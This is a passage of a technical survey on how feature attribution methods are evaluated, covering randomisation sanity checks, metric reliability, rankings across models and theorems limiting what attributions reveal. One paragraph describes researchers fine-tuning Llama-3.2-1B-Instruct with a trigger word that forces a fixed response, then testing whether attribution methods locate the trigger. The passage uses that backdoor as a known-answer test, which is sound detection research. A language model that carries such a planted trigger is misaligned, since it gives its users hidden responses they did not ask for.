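| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

These are each method's best results, chosen after Arras and colleagues scored many settings against the known correct answers. The settings mattered a great deal. Integrated Gradients, for example, had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the average colour as its replacement value but only 0.27 with black. Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit large objects better, and its rank accuracy rose to 0.55 when the target covered more than 1,000 pixels. Samek, a co-author of the study, is also one of the inventors of LRP.

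The test still assumes that the network uses the target object. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. The best methods scored about the same on these as on all questions (LRP 0.87, Integrated Gradients 0.70). This is only indirect support for the assumption, because it relies on the methods being tested. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the network might use shadows to recognise shapes, and their answer key counts shadows as background.

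Guided backpropagation's good result conflicts with its failure in the randomisation checks. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the checks, which alter the model. But a method that tends to highlight objects regardless of what the network has learned would also do fairly well on scenes where only objects matter.

### From small constructed models to large ones

An attribution method might fail on a network that counts coloured pixels but work on one that recognises a thousand kinds of object, since the two networks have little in common. Zhang and colleagues reply that developers usually present a method as suitable for any network of a given type, so a single counterexample refutes that claim, though passing the test proves very little. Their reply is correct, but a counterexample matters to a user only if the user's own network resembles the one that was tested.

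Zhang and colleagues also looked for the same faults in VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted different objects in the same photograph depending on the replacement value. DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and LIME's maps changed with the choice of super-pixels. This is decent evidence that the sensitivity to settings carries over to VGG16, since differences between maps are visible without knowing the correct answer. It cannot show which map is right, because they compared the maps by eye and acknowledge that they don't know which pixels VGG16 uses. They also remark that SAM's super-pixels gave LIME maps closer to human perception, which is again a finding about plausibility.

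Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training ordinary networks on the same tables as their hand-built ones. On cancellation, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 with the hand-built network and 0.060 with the trained one. Shapley value sampling had errors of 0.055 and 0.068, so it lost its clear lead. They suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves fewer gradients at zero. But Integrated Gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so the two networks must also give different outputs somewhere between the reference values and the real inputs. A hand-built network can therefore make a method's weakness look worse than it is on a trained network doing the same task.

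Their largest model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They trained two versions, one of which obeyed the trigger more reliably. In that version, removing one word at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger word, while Shapley value sampling put 67% there and Integrated Gradients 4%. In the other version, the methods ranked in the same order, but none put more than 8% on the trigger. The methods may have missed a real dependence, or this version may have depended less on the trigger. With a trained model, it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

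## Randomisation checks and the reliability of the metrics

A network with random weights has learned nothing from its training data, so if its attribution for a photograph matches a trained network's, the attribution can't be showing anything the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Neither check requires knowing the correct attribution.

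### Randomising the weights or the labels

The weight check starts at the network's output and works down:

1. Compute the attribution for an input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the attribution again.
3. Measure how similar the two attributions are.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until every layer is random.

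Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks trained on MNIST digits and on pictures of clothing. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores. For ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and compared the directions of the edges in each map.

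For the label check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Since the labels were meaningless, the network could only memorise them. An attribution that is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels cannot show how images relate to labels. If the images were CT scans with shuffled diagnoses, for example, such an attribution could not explain why a scan suggests a disease.

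The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both checks. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's. When the network was trained on random labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

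Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the signs of the attributions were ignored, but fell to about zero almost immediately when the signs were kept.

For example, this can happen when an image of ten pixels, seven of them blank with a value of zero, is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random weights. The blank pixels score zero both times, so they tie for last place when pixels are ranked by absolute score. The three inked pixels take the top three places in a random order. The average rank correlation is 0.96. If the scores keep their signs and the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the average is 0.

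Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods whose output hardly changed to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without using a model. These outlines can look like a convincing explanation because people usually expect the model to use the object.

An attribution method can pass the randomisation checks without being faithful. Random noise passes because it is different every time. A method that gave each feature the negative of its true contribution would also pass. In the loan model from the first section, its attributions would change whenever the coefficients did.

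### Why a faithful attribution might not change much

Researchers soon began ranking methods by the amount of change in the weight check. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, after noticing that the weight check and perturbation tests conflicted. They replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded the drop in output for three networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation did worse than all three on the weight check.

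One cause is the similarity measure, SSIM. It depends on how strongly two patches vary together, so two maps of unrelated noise score near zero, which counts as an excellent result. If a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.8, adding independent noise to both, with the same variance as the maps, lowers the correlation to 0.4. The method then looks more sensitive to the weights, although the noise has only made its maps worse. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they score well on this measure.

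The other cause is that the test randomises layers from the output down, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers pass on no signal from a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the layers above, and a faithful attribution should give it a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a result for a neuron with random weights which implies that, if one group of inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size and the strong group raises the neuron's output, the chance that the weak group raises it by more is at most about 3%.

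Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for its 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. Because its behaviour had barely changed, a faithful attribution should have changed little.

They conclude that the randomisation check can show whether an attribution responds to the weights, but can't rank the methods that do. This conclusion seems right, and it doesn't depend on their perturbation test, which is weaker evidence. Blurring a region destroys its edges and textures, so a method that only highlights edges might do well on that test with any image classifier. Most of the researchers had also helped to develop LRP.

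The result of a randomisation check also depends on the task. When an image contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, so the check can't show whether the method ignores the network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made images with more than one object and trained networks to label them by different objects, such as the digit or the shape. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave maps visibly different from those of a random network, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these checks to prefer one method to the other.

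### Attempts to repair the weight check

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) first reversed the order, randomising from the input up. The attributions from every method they tested then changed more, and the differences between methods shrank. Attributions from guided backpropagation and a version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed considerably. Both orders end with the same fully random network, so the differences between their results must come from the stages in between.

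They then proposed two new versions of the check. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each attribution over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before measuring similarity. The results for gradient-based methods became much worse, while those for guided backpropagation hardly changed. However, the largest gap in SSIM between two methods on VGG16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34.

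Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

result = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

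A higher result is better, because an attribution should be more disordered for a network that has learned nothing than for a trained one. Random scores are equally disordered for both networks, so they should get about zero. They usually ranked near the bottom, though LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each ranked below them in some settings. Guided backpropagation ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original finding.

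Efficient MPRT has a serious gap of its own, because the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If the trained network's map highlights a dog and the random network's map has the same scores in different places, the result is zero, as it would be if the map hadn't changed.

Even in recent work, the choice of similarity measure can decide the outcome of a randomisation check. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a vision transformer with built-in attribution maps, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after full randomisation, which suggests that almost nothing changed. But the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is always high for smooth maps without negative scores, because they share a large constant part.

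Randomisation checks are more informative when they measure how much similarity to expect between attribution maps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on explaining graph-based weather models, compares the trained model's attributions with those of randomised models. It also compares the randomised models' attributions with one another, and every attribution with the input itself. If two random networks give similar maps, the similarity must come from the input, the architecture or the method, so the similarity between trained and random networks' maps should be judged against that level.

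### Borrowing from psychological testing

The metrics from the earlier sections also need checking. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies methods that psychologists use to judge tests of qualities nobody can observe directly. It examines AOPC in both removal orders and a faithfulness correlation that changes one pixel at a time, using one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and a Sobel edge detector.

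In psychology, a test is unreliable if different raters score the same people very differently. Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater and asked whether the images agreed on how to rank the attribution methods. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table shows α for the four attribution methods, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC.

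| Metric | Removed pixels set to the mean | Removed pixels set to random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, highest-scored first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest-scored first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

None comes close to 0.65. The averages over all 10,000 test images were very precise, so the metrics could still identify the best method on average, but these averages are a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. A method may really be more faithful on some images than on others, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed.

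A clearer failure is that the edge detector, which never uses the network, was among the two best methods when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with the mean removes little that the network needs. Gradient times input was the worst method in that order but the best when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and replaced with the mean.

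Different metrics also gave inconsistent results for the same attributions. Across the test images, the correlation between AOPC (highest-scored first) and the faithfulness correlation was 0.34 for gradients and 0.00 for SHAP. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics do not measure the same quantity. They tested only one small network, and present their results as showing that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

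Chan and colleagues (2022) used a simpler criterion, counting how often a metric scores a real attribution above a random one. A metric that does so only half the time is useless for comparing methods. A high count is some evidence that a metric is reliable, but it is limited because an edge detector's map isn't random either, and a metric could score it above a random attribution for the same reasons.

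### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a set of tests for metrics that doesn't require a known answer. They expect any good metric's scores to hardly change when a small change to the input or the weights leaves the prediction the same, and to change a lot when a disruptive change to either alters the prediction. MetaQuantus tests for both.

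MetaQuantus measures both the rankings and the size of the scores after each kind of change. It averages the four results into one number between 0 and 1, where higher is better. On ImageNet, pixel flipping got 0.698, the original weight check 0.697 and the pointing game 0.537. Faithfulness correlation got the lowest result of the ten metrics, at 0.480.

A perfect 1 is harder to reach than it looks. To check whether small changes affect the scores, Hedström and colleagues test for a statistical difference between the scores before and after the changes, and treat a high p-value as good. But when two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation both got about 0.52 on this part, which may be close to the best a noisy but unbiased metric can do.

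The test of disruptive changes recomputes the attribution for the disrupted model and treats a fall in its faithfulness score as the correct result. The deeper problem is that the new attribution can be just as faithful to the disrupted model as the old one was to the original. If random numbers replace the coefficients of the loan model, multiplying each new coefficient by the feature's value still gives the exact contributions. A perfect metric would give both attributions the highest score, and MetaQuantus would penalise it because the score did not fall.

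Hedström and colleagues (2024) used MetaQuantus to compare their repaired weight checks, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, with the original. Each scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, usually by less than 0.1. This modestly supports the repairs, but it shows only that they are more stable and reactive, not that they rank attribution methods correctly.

### Rankings that depend on the model and the dataset

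*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended Tomsett and colleagues' comparison to 14 metrics and eight image datasets, and also found that different metrics seem to measure different properties. This is partly because the metrics test different parts of the attribution. Removing the highest-scored pixels first tests the top of the ranking, removing the lowest-scored first tests the bottom, and infidelity tests all the scores. An attribution can be accurate about the few most important pixels and wrong about the rest, so two metrics can give it different results and both be correct.

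Results on one dataset often did not hold on another, even for the weight check. On some datasets, DeepSHAP did no better than DeepLIFT, which needs less computation but has weaker theoretical support. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise rerunning the metrics for each new use. To measure faithfulness correlation, they also propose removing whole image segments instead of scattered pixels, which gave a clearer signal on large images.

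Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, varied the model, the dataset and the removal order separately. They tested eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of a convolutional network and a dataset, removing pixels in both orders, for a total of 26 cases. The datasets covered satellite images, food, everyday objects and scenes. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation and called anything above 0.8 strong.

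| What differed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The model | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is fairly strict. With eight methods, the correlation drops to 0.76 if one method falls from first place to fifth and the others keep their order. But some changes were large. Guided backpropagation did very well on VGG-19 with ImageNet but was third from last on the same architecture with food photographs.

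Rankings were far more stable within one training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the satellite images, and the rankings from the last three versions were almost identical. Random measurement error is therefore unlikely to have caused the disagreements between models. The rankings seem to be repeatable for a particular network and test, but they don't generalise to other networks. Some of the variation between networks may be real, since a method can be more faithful to one network than to another.

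They also tried ROAD, whose fill Rong and colleagues had designed to make the two removal orders agree. On four randomly chosen cases, ROAD gave no strong correlations either, so it did no better than simply removing the pixels. Four cases are few, and most of the comparisons between them changed both the model and the dataset. But two comparisons changed only the removal order, as in the CIFAR-10 tests where ROAD had worked well, and their correlations were still below 0.8.

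### Meta-Rank and what an overall ranking hides

Since no single case gives a general answer, Duan and colleagues combine all 26 into one score for each method, which they call Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods A and B, they find the share P of cases in which A ranked higher, and convert it to log odds:

score of A − score of B = log(P / (1 − P))

If A wins 20 of the 26 cases, its score should be log(20/6) = 1.2 higher than B's. Eight methods give 28 such equations, which together determine the scores.

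| Method | Meta-Rank |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap between the top two methods, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, corresponds to the first winning about 56% of cases, so a user with a new network would have little reason to choose it over the second.

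An overall score can also hide strong disagreement between cases. Suppose three methods rank A, B, C in one case, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third. Each method comes first once and last once, so the best fit to the equations gives all three a score of 0. Three methods that were equally good in every case would also score 0, even though choosing the right method for each case matters a great deal in the first example and not at all in the second.

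Meta-Rank also ignores the size of each win and counts every case equally. Ten of the 26 cases use the satellite images and four use scenes, so the satellite images have two and a half times as much influence as the scenes. A different but equally reasonable selection of cases could change the order of methods whose scores are close.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that removing pixels can disturb a network, but expect this effect to average out over a wide range of cases. Averaging reduces errors that differ from case to case, but it can't remove a bias that all the cases share, and all 26 cases use the same basic removal procedure. The top three methods all give a pixel more credit the further it is from a replacement value. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, replacing removed pixels with zeros favours gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. If the same effect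 occurs in this benchmark, adding more networks and datasets would make the leaderboard more stable without making it more accurate.

### Reliable metrics can measure the wrong thing

A metric can seem reliable without measuring faithfulness. For example, a metric that scored each attribution map by how closely it matched the edges in the photograph would not measure faithfulness, because it would never use the model. It would still need no replacement value, give the same result every time and usually score real attributions above random ones. It would probably also rank methods similarly on many networks.

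The original weight randomisation check comes uncomfortably close to this. It had almost the highest MetaQuantus score on ImageNet, even though pure noise can do extremely well on the check.

Tomsett and colleagues say that a valid metric must be reliable, though a reliable one need not be valid. This is true for repeated measurements of the same attribution, but a valid metric may still rank methods differently on different models, because the most faithful method may differ between models. Requiring the same ranking across models could lead researchers to reject an accurate metric in favour of one that responds mainly to the appearance of the attribution maps.

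Testing a metric's validity requires a case with a known answer, and even a stable metric can fail badly on one. Insertion's rankings hardly depended on the replacement value, but it ranked methods no better than chance on Zhang and colleagues' erratic hand-built network.

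## What can be proved about attributions and their tests

Proofs show that an attribution can be correct about one aspect of a model and useless for another, which helps explain why the tests disagree.

### Complete scores leave the slope open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's output at the replacement values. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

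Take a model with one feature x, which has a value of 1 and a replacement value of 0. Suppose that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Completeness then forces the score to be 1 − 0 = 1, whatever the model does elsewhere. Three such models behave very differently near the input:

| Model | Slope at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 | Score from any complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7x − 6x² | −5 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
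| 4x² − 3x | 5 | 1.54 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a small increase in x would lower the output, raise it or hardly change it. This remains true if the model also adds functions of other features, because linearity keeps the score for x at 1.

In the general theorem, a user chooses between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Any rule that decides from the attribution has a worst-case probability of being correct under each hypothesis, meaning the lowest over all models that fit that hypothesis. These two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin toss is correct with probability one half under each hypothesis, which also adds up to 1, so no rule does better than guessing in the worst case.

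The theorem applies to classes of models rich enough that behaviour near the input does not constrain the output at the replacement values. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also applies only to questions about a region around the input that excludes the replacement values. Many practical questions are of this kind. A refused applicant may want to know whether raising a feature would help, and a developer may want to know whether the model responds to a spurious feature at all.

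This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead on ordinary networks. Nor does it show that the score of 1 is wrong, because the output differs by exactly 1 from the output at the replacement value. The score would do perfectly on a test that sets x to zero. But a test that raises x to 1.1 would show the first model's output falling by 0.56, when a score of 1 per unit implies a rise of 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that bear on it, though here a single run at 1.1 is enough.

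Completeness is also poor evidence of faithfulness in a benchmark. As Sarpong and Commey point out, it is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset or network. Checking whether Integrated Gradients scores add up can therefore reveal numerical errors, but nothing about the model. Agreement between methods with the same properties isn't strong evidence either, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

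### Correct scores can be uninformative

Plain gradients are not complete, so this theorem does not apply to them. In the one-feature example they give the correct slopes of −5, 0 and 5, but a slope may hold only in a tiny region. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that would otherwise be possible.

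Gradients fail this test for differentiable functions in general. Given any finite set of other inputs, we can change the function within a small enough area around the explained input to give it any gradient there, without changing its outputs on that set. The gradient therefore tells us nothing about those outputs. Gradients become informative if there is a fixed limit on how fast they can change.

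SHAP fails in the same way for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of trees that each use one feature. For such a model, SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution relative to its average, but these scores give no information about the model's predictions on other inputs. Günther and colleagues give a simpler example of a perfectly faithful but useless explanation, one that just repeats the model's output.

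SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but only in the weak sense that the explanation sometimes rules something out. The proof for depth K compares predictions on about 2ᴷ inputs, or about a million for a depth of 20. Real models have some limit on their complexity, so the theorems don't establish how much an attribution reveals about any one of them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. As the bonus in the loan model showed, separate scores for two features cannot record an interaction between them, but a single score for the pair can. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

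*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair of features) when features are strongly correlated. One model may rely more on feature A, while an equally accurate model relies more on B, a near-duplicate of A. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. A tester who retrains a model and penalises an attribution for changing may be penalising it for correctly reflecting a change in the model.

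### Adding the same function to every class score

A classifier usually computes a raw score fᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every raw score multiplies every exponential by exp(g(x)), which cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction, so no probability changes for any input. But the gradient of each raw score changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, the gradient can become almost anything.

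Suppose the raw score for "cat" is 3x₁ and the raw score for "dog" is x₁. The gradient of the cat score is 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Adding 10x₂ to both scores raises the gradient for x₂ to 10, which makes x₂ look like the most important feature. But x₂ still has no effect on the probability of "cat", which depends only on the difference between the scores, 2x₁.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single raw score is meaningless on its own. This problem affects plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM when they start from a raw score, as they often do, and by the same algebra it affects Integrated Gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. After a change to the network that did not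 alter its probabilities, Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The paper extends the argument to LRP and DeepLIFT.

The shift does not change gradients of the probability or of the training loss. The gradient of the loss for class i is −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, and adding g to every fⱼ contributes −∇g + ∇g = 0, because the probabilities add up to 1. But the loss gradient can change a lot when the loss barely changes. Adding a ripple ε sin(mx) to the loss changes the loss by at most ε but changes its gradient by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the gradient by up to 10. The loss gradient is also close to zero when the model is very confident, so a small disturbance can be much larger than the gradient itself.

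The shift also distorts perturbation tests based on raw scores, because the measured drop includes the change in g. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using probabilities or accuracy instead.

Nobody deliberately adds such a function when training an ordinary network, and the network's gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect they look sensible because the raw scores also reflect how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained several versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that made its raw scores a better model of the images, and another had a penalty on large gradients. They then removed the pixels that each version's gradients ranked least important and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the altered images.

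Gradients from these two versions did better than the ordinary network's own gradients, so an attribution computed from a different model beat one computed from the model under test. This may be because networks trained on the same photographs rely on similar pixels, and because the ordinary network's own gradients are too noisy to predict the effect of large changes. A good result on a perturbation test doesn't prove that an attribution's details come from the model it is supposed to describe.

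### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods each fit a simple linear model to the complicated one and use its coefficients as the scores. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs on which the two models should match, and in how they measure the mismatch. The table leaves out C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features that uses the same noise as SmoothGrad.

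| Method | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The input with vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | The input with random noise added to every feature |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 |
| Occlusion | Single features, one at a time |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random sets of features switched off, weighted differently by each method |

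The model 7x − 6x² from the table of slopes shows why one line cannot approximate a model well everywhere. The line through its value at x = 1 with the correct slope of −5 predicts 0.5 at x = 1.1, close to the true 0.44, but predicts 6 at x = 0, where the output is 0. A line through the same point with a slope of 1 is exact at x = 0 but predicts 1.1 at x = 1.1.

Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs when approximating the model being explained. Every explanation of this kind is a linear model, so each must have an error of at least d on some input. An explanation may fit one neighbourhood well, but it will have this error in any neighbourhood that contains that input. If the model being explained is itself linear, d is zero and the same explanation can be right everywhere.

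The theorem is a fairly weak guarantee of disagreement. The bad neighbourhood may lie in a part of the input space that no user cares about, and the same explanation may well be best in two realistic neighbourhoods. The experiment by Han and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and used each method to pick the least important features for 100 test cases. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when those features were set to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. Picard and colleagues later proved a matching result for deletion scores on linear models.

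To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that a method should recover the model exactly if the model is linear. On continuous features, gradients and SmoothGrad pass because they return the coefficients, while Integrated Gradients and LIME fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This rule favours one question over another, since in the loan model coefficient times value correctly answers how much income contributed. For features that are either present or absent, such as words, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, and their framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or DeepLIFT.

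### Three criteria with three different winners

Tests of faithfulness can conflict even when every calculation is exact. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove this for every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using one model with four features. The model's output is 20 with all four present, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the tester selects the two highest-scored features.

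| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature comes last on both of the other criteria. Keeping only its top two features retains just 1 of the 20 points. The model isn't erratic, because adding a feature never lowers its output, and there is no sampling noise. The proof shows only that such reversals are possible, so benchmarks are needed to measure how often they happen on real data.

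Shanklin and colleagues then break each criterion into three choices for the tester: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to aggregate the assessments. They call these choices together a faithfulness specification. A single formula, the faithfulness functional, turns any such specification into a score.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
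|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Actual drop paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Drop in output | None needed |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed, a few more each time | Drop in output | Average |
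| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | Drop in output, where smaller is better | None needed |

In this scheme, AOPC and comprehensiveness differ only in their comparisons. The scheme covers eight criteria but excludes retraining tests, which change the model as well as the input.

### What a credit-denial notice can settle

The three choices are easier to make when the explanation has a definite purpose. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The procedure from Wells Fargo groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, then lists the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

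A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and one of its aims is to show people where they fell short. Both purposes favour comparing the applicant with a reference profile that only just qualifies. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. A notice based on that profile might name a factor on which the applicant was already good enough. The official interpretation of the law supports but does not require a reference near the threshold. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with all applicants.

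It is harder to decide how to attribute the effect of an interaction. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each interacting feature, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting feature alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

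Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither factor appears among the reasons. The law requires accurate principal reasons but doesn't prescribe how to rank factors that act jointly, so a lender has to choose a rule and defend it.

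### One badly measured target, or several

Researchers who see faithfulness as a single target can point to plenty of measurement error. Grey patches disrupt networks' predictions, random sampling adds noise to infidelity scores, and replacement values can add evidence. Removing such errors sometimes helps. On the colour-counting network of Zhang and colleagues, insertion agreed much better with the known answer once the network stopped behaving erratically on unfamiliar colours. If measurement error caused all the disagreement between tests, better measurement would bring their results closer together.

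The argument for a family of targets is that criteria can disagree even when there is no error. The four-feature model above has no error, yet each of its three criteria has a different winner. In Shanklin and colleagues' view, this happens because an attribution must be accurate but does not itself specify what it claims. Highlighting a set of words, for example, may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and one claim can be true while the other is false.

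Their argument is limited because the functional admits only criteria that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, which partly builds in a shared standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful attribution must describe the network's internal computation would dispute that standard, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that this view is possible. For tests based on outputs, however, the family of targets, together with measurement error, is the better account.

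When two replacement values give different rankings, the right response can therefore depend on the setting. If a tester wants to know what an image classifier does without the information in a region, grey and blur are both imperfect ways of removing it, and the tester should look for the one that does less harm. If a lender compares a refused applicant first with a barely approved one and then with an excellent one, both rankings may be correct, in which case better measurement will not make them agree.

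## Adapting tests and methods to each data type

Researchers designed most of these tests for images, where blacking out a pixel leaves the image the same size. But deleting a word shortens the text, and deleting an edge from a graph changes which nodes are connected. Anyone who applies a test to a new data type has to choose a unit of attribution and decide what it means to remove one.

| Data type | Usual unit | Common ways to remove it | Typical error |
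|---|---|---|---|
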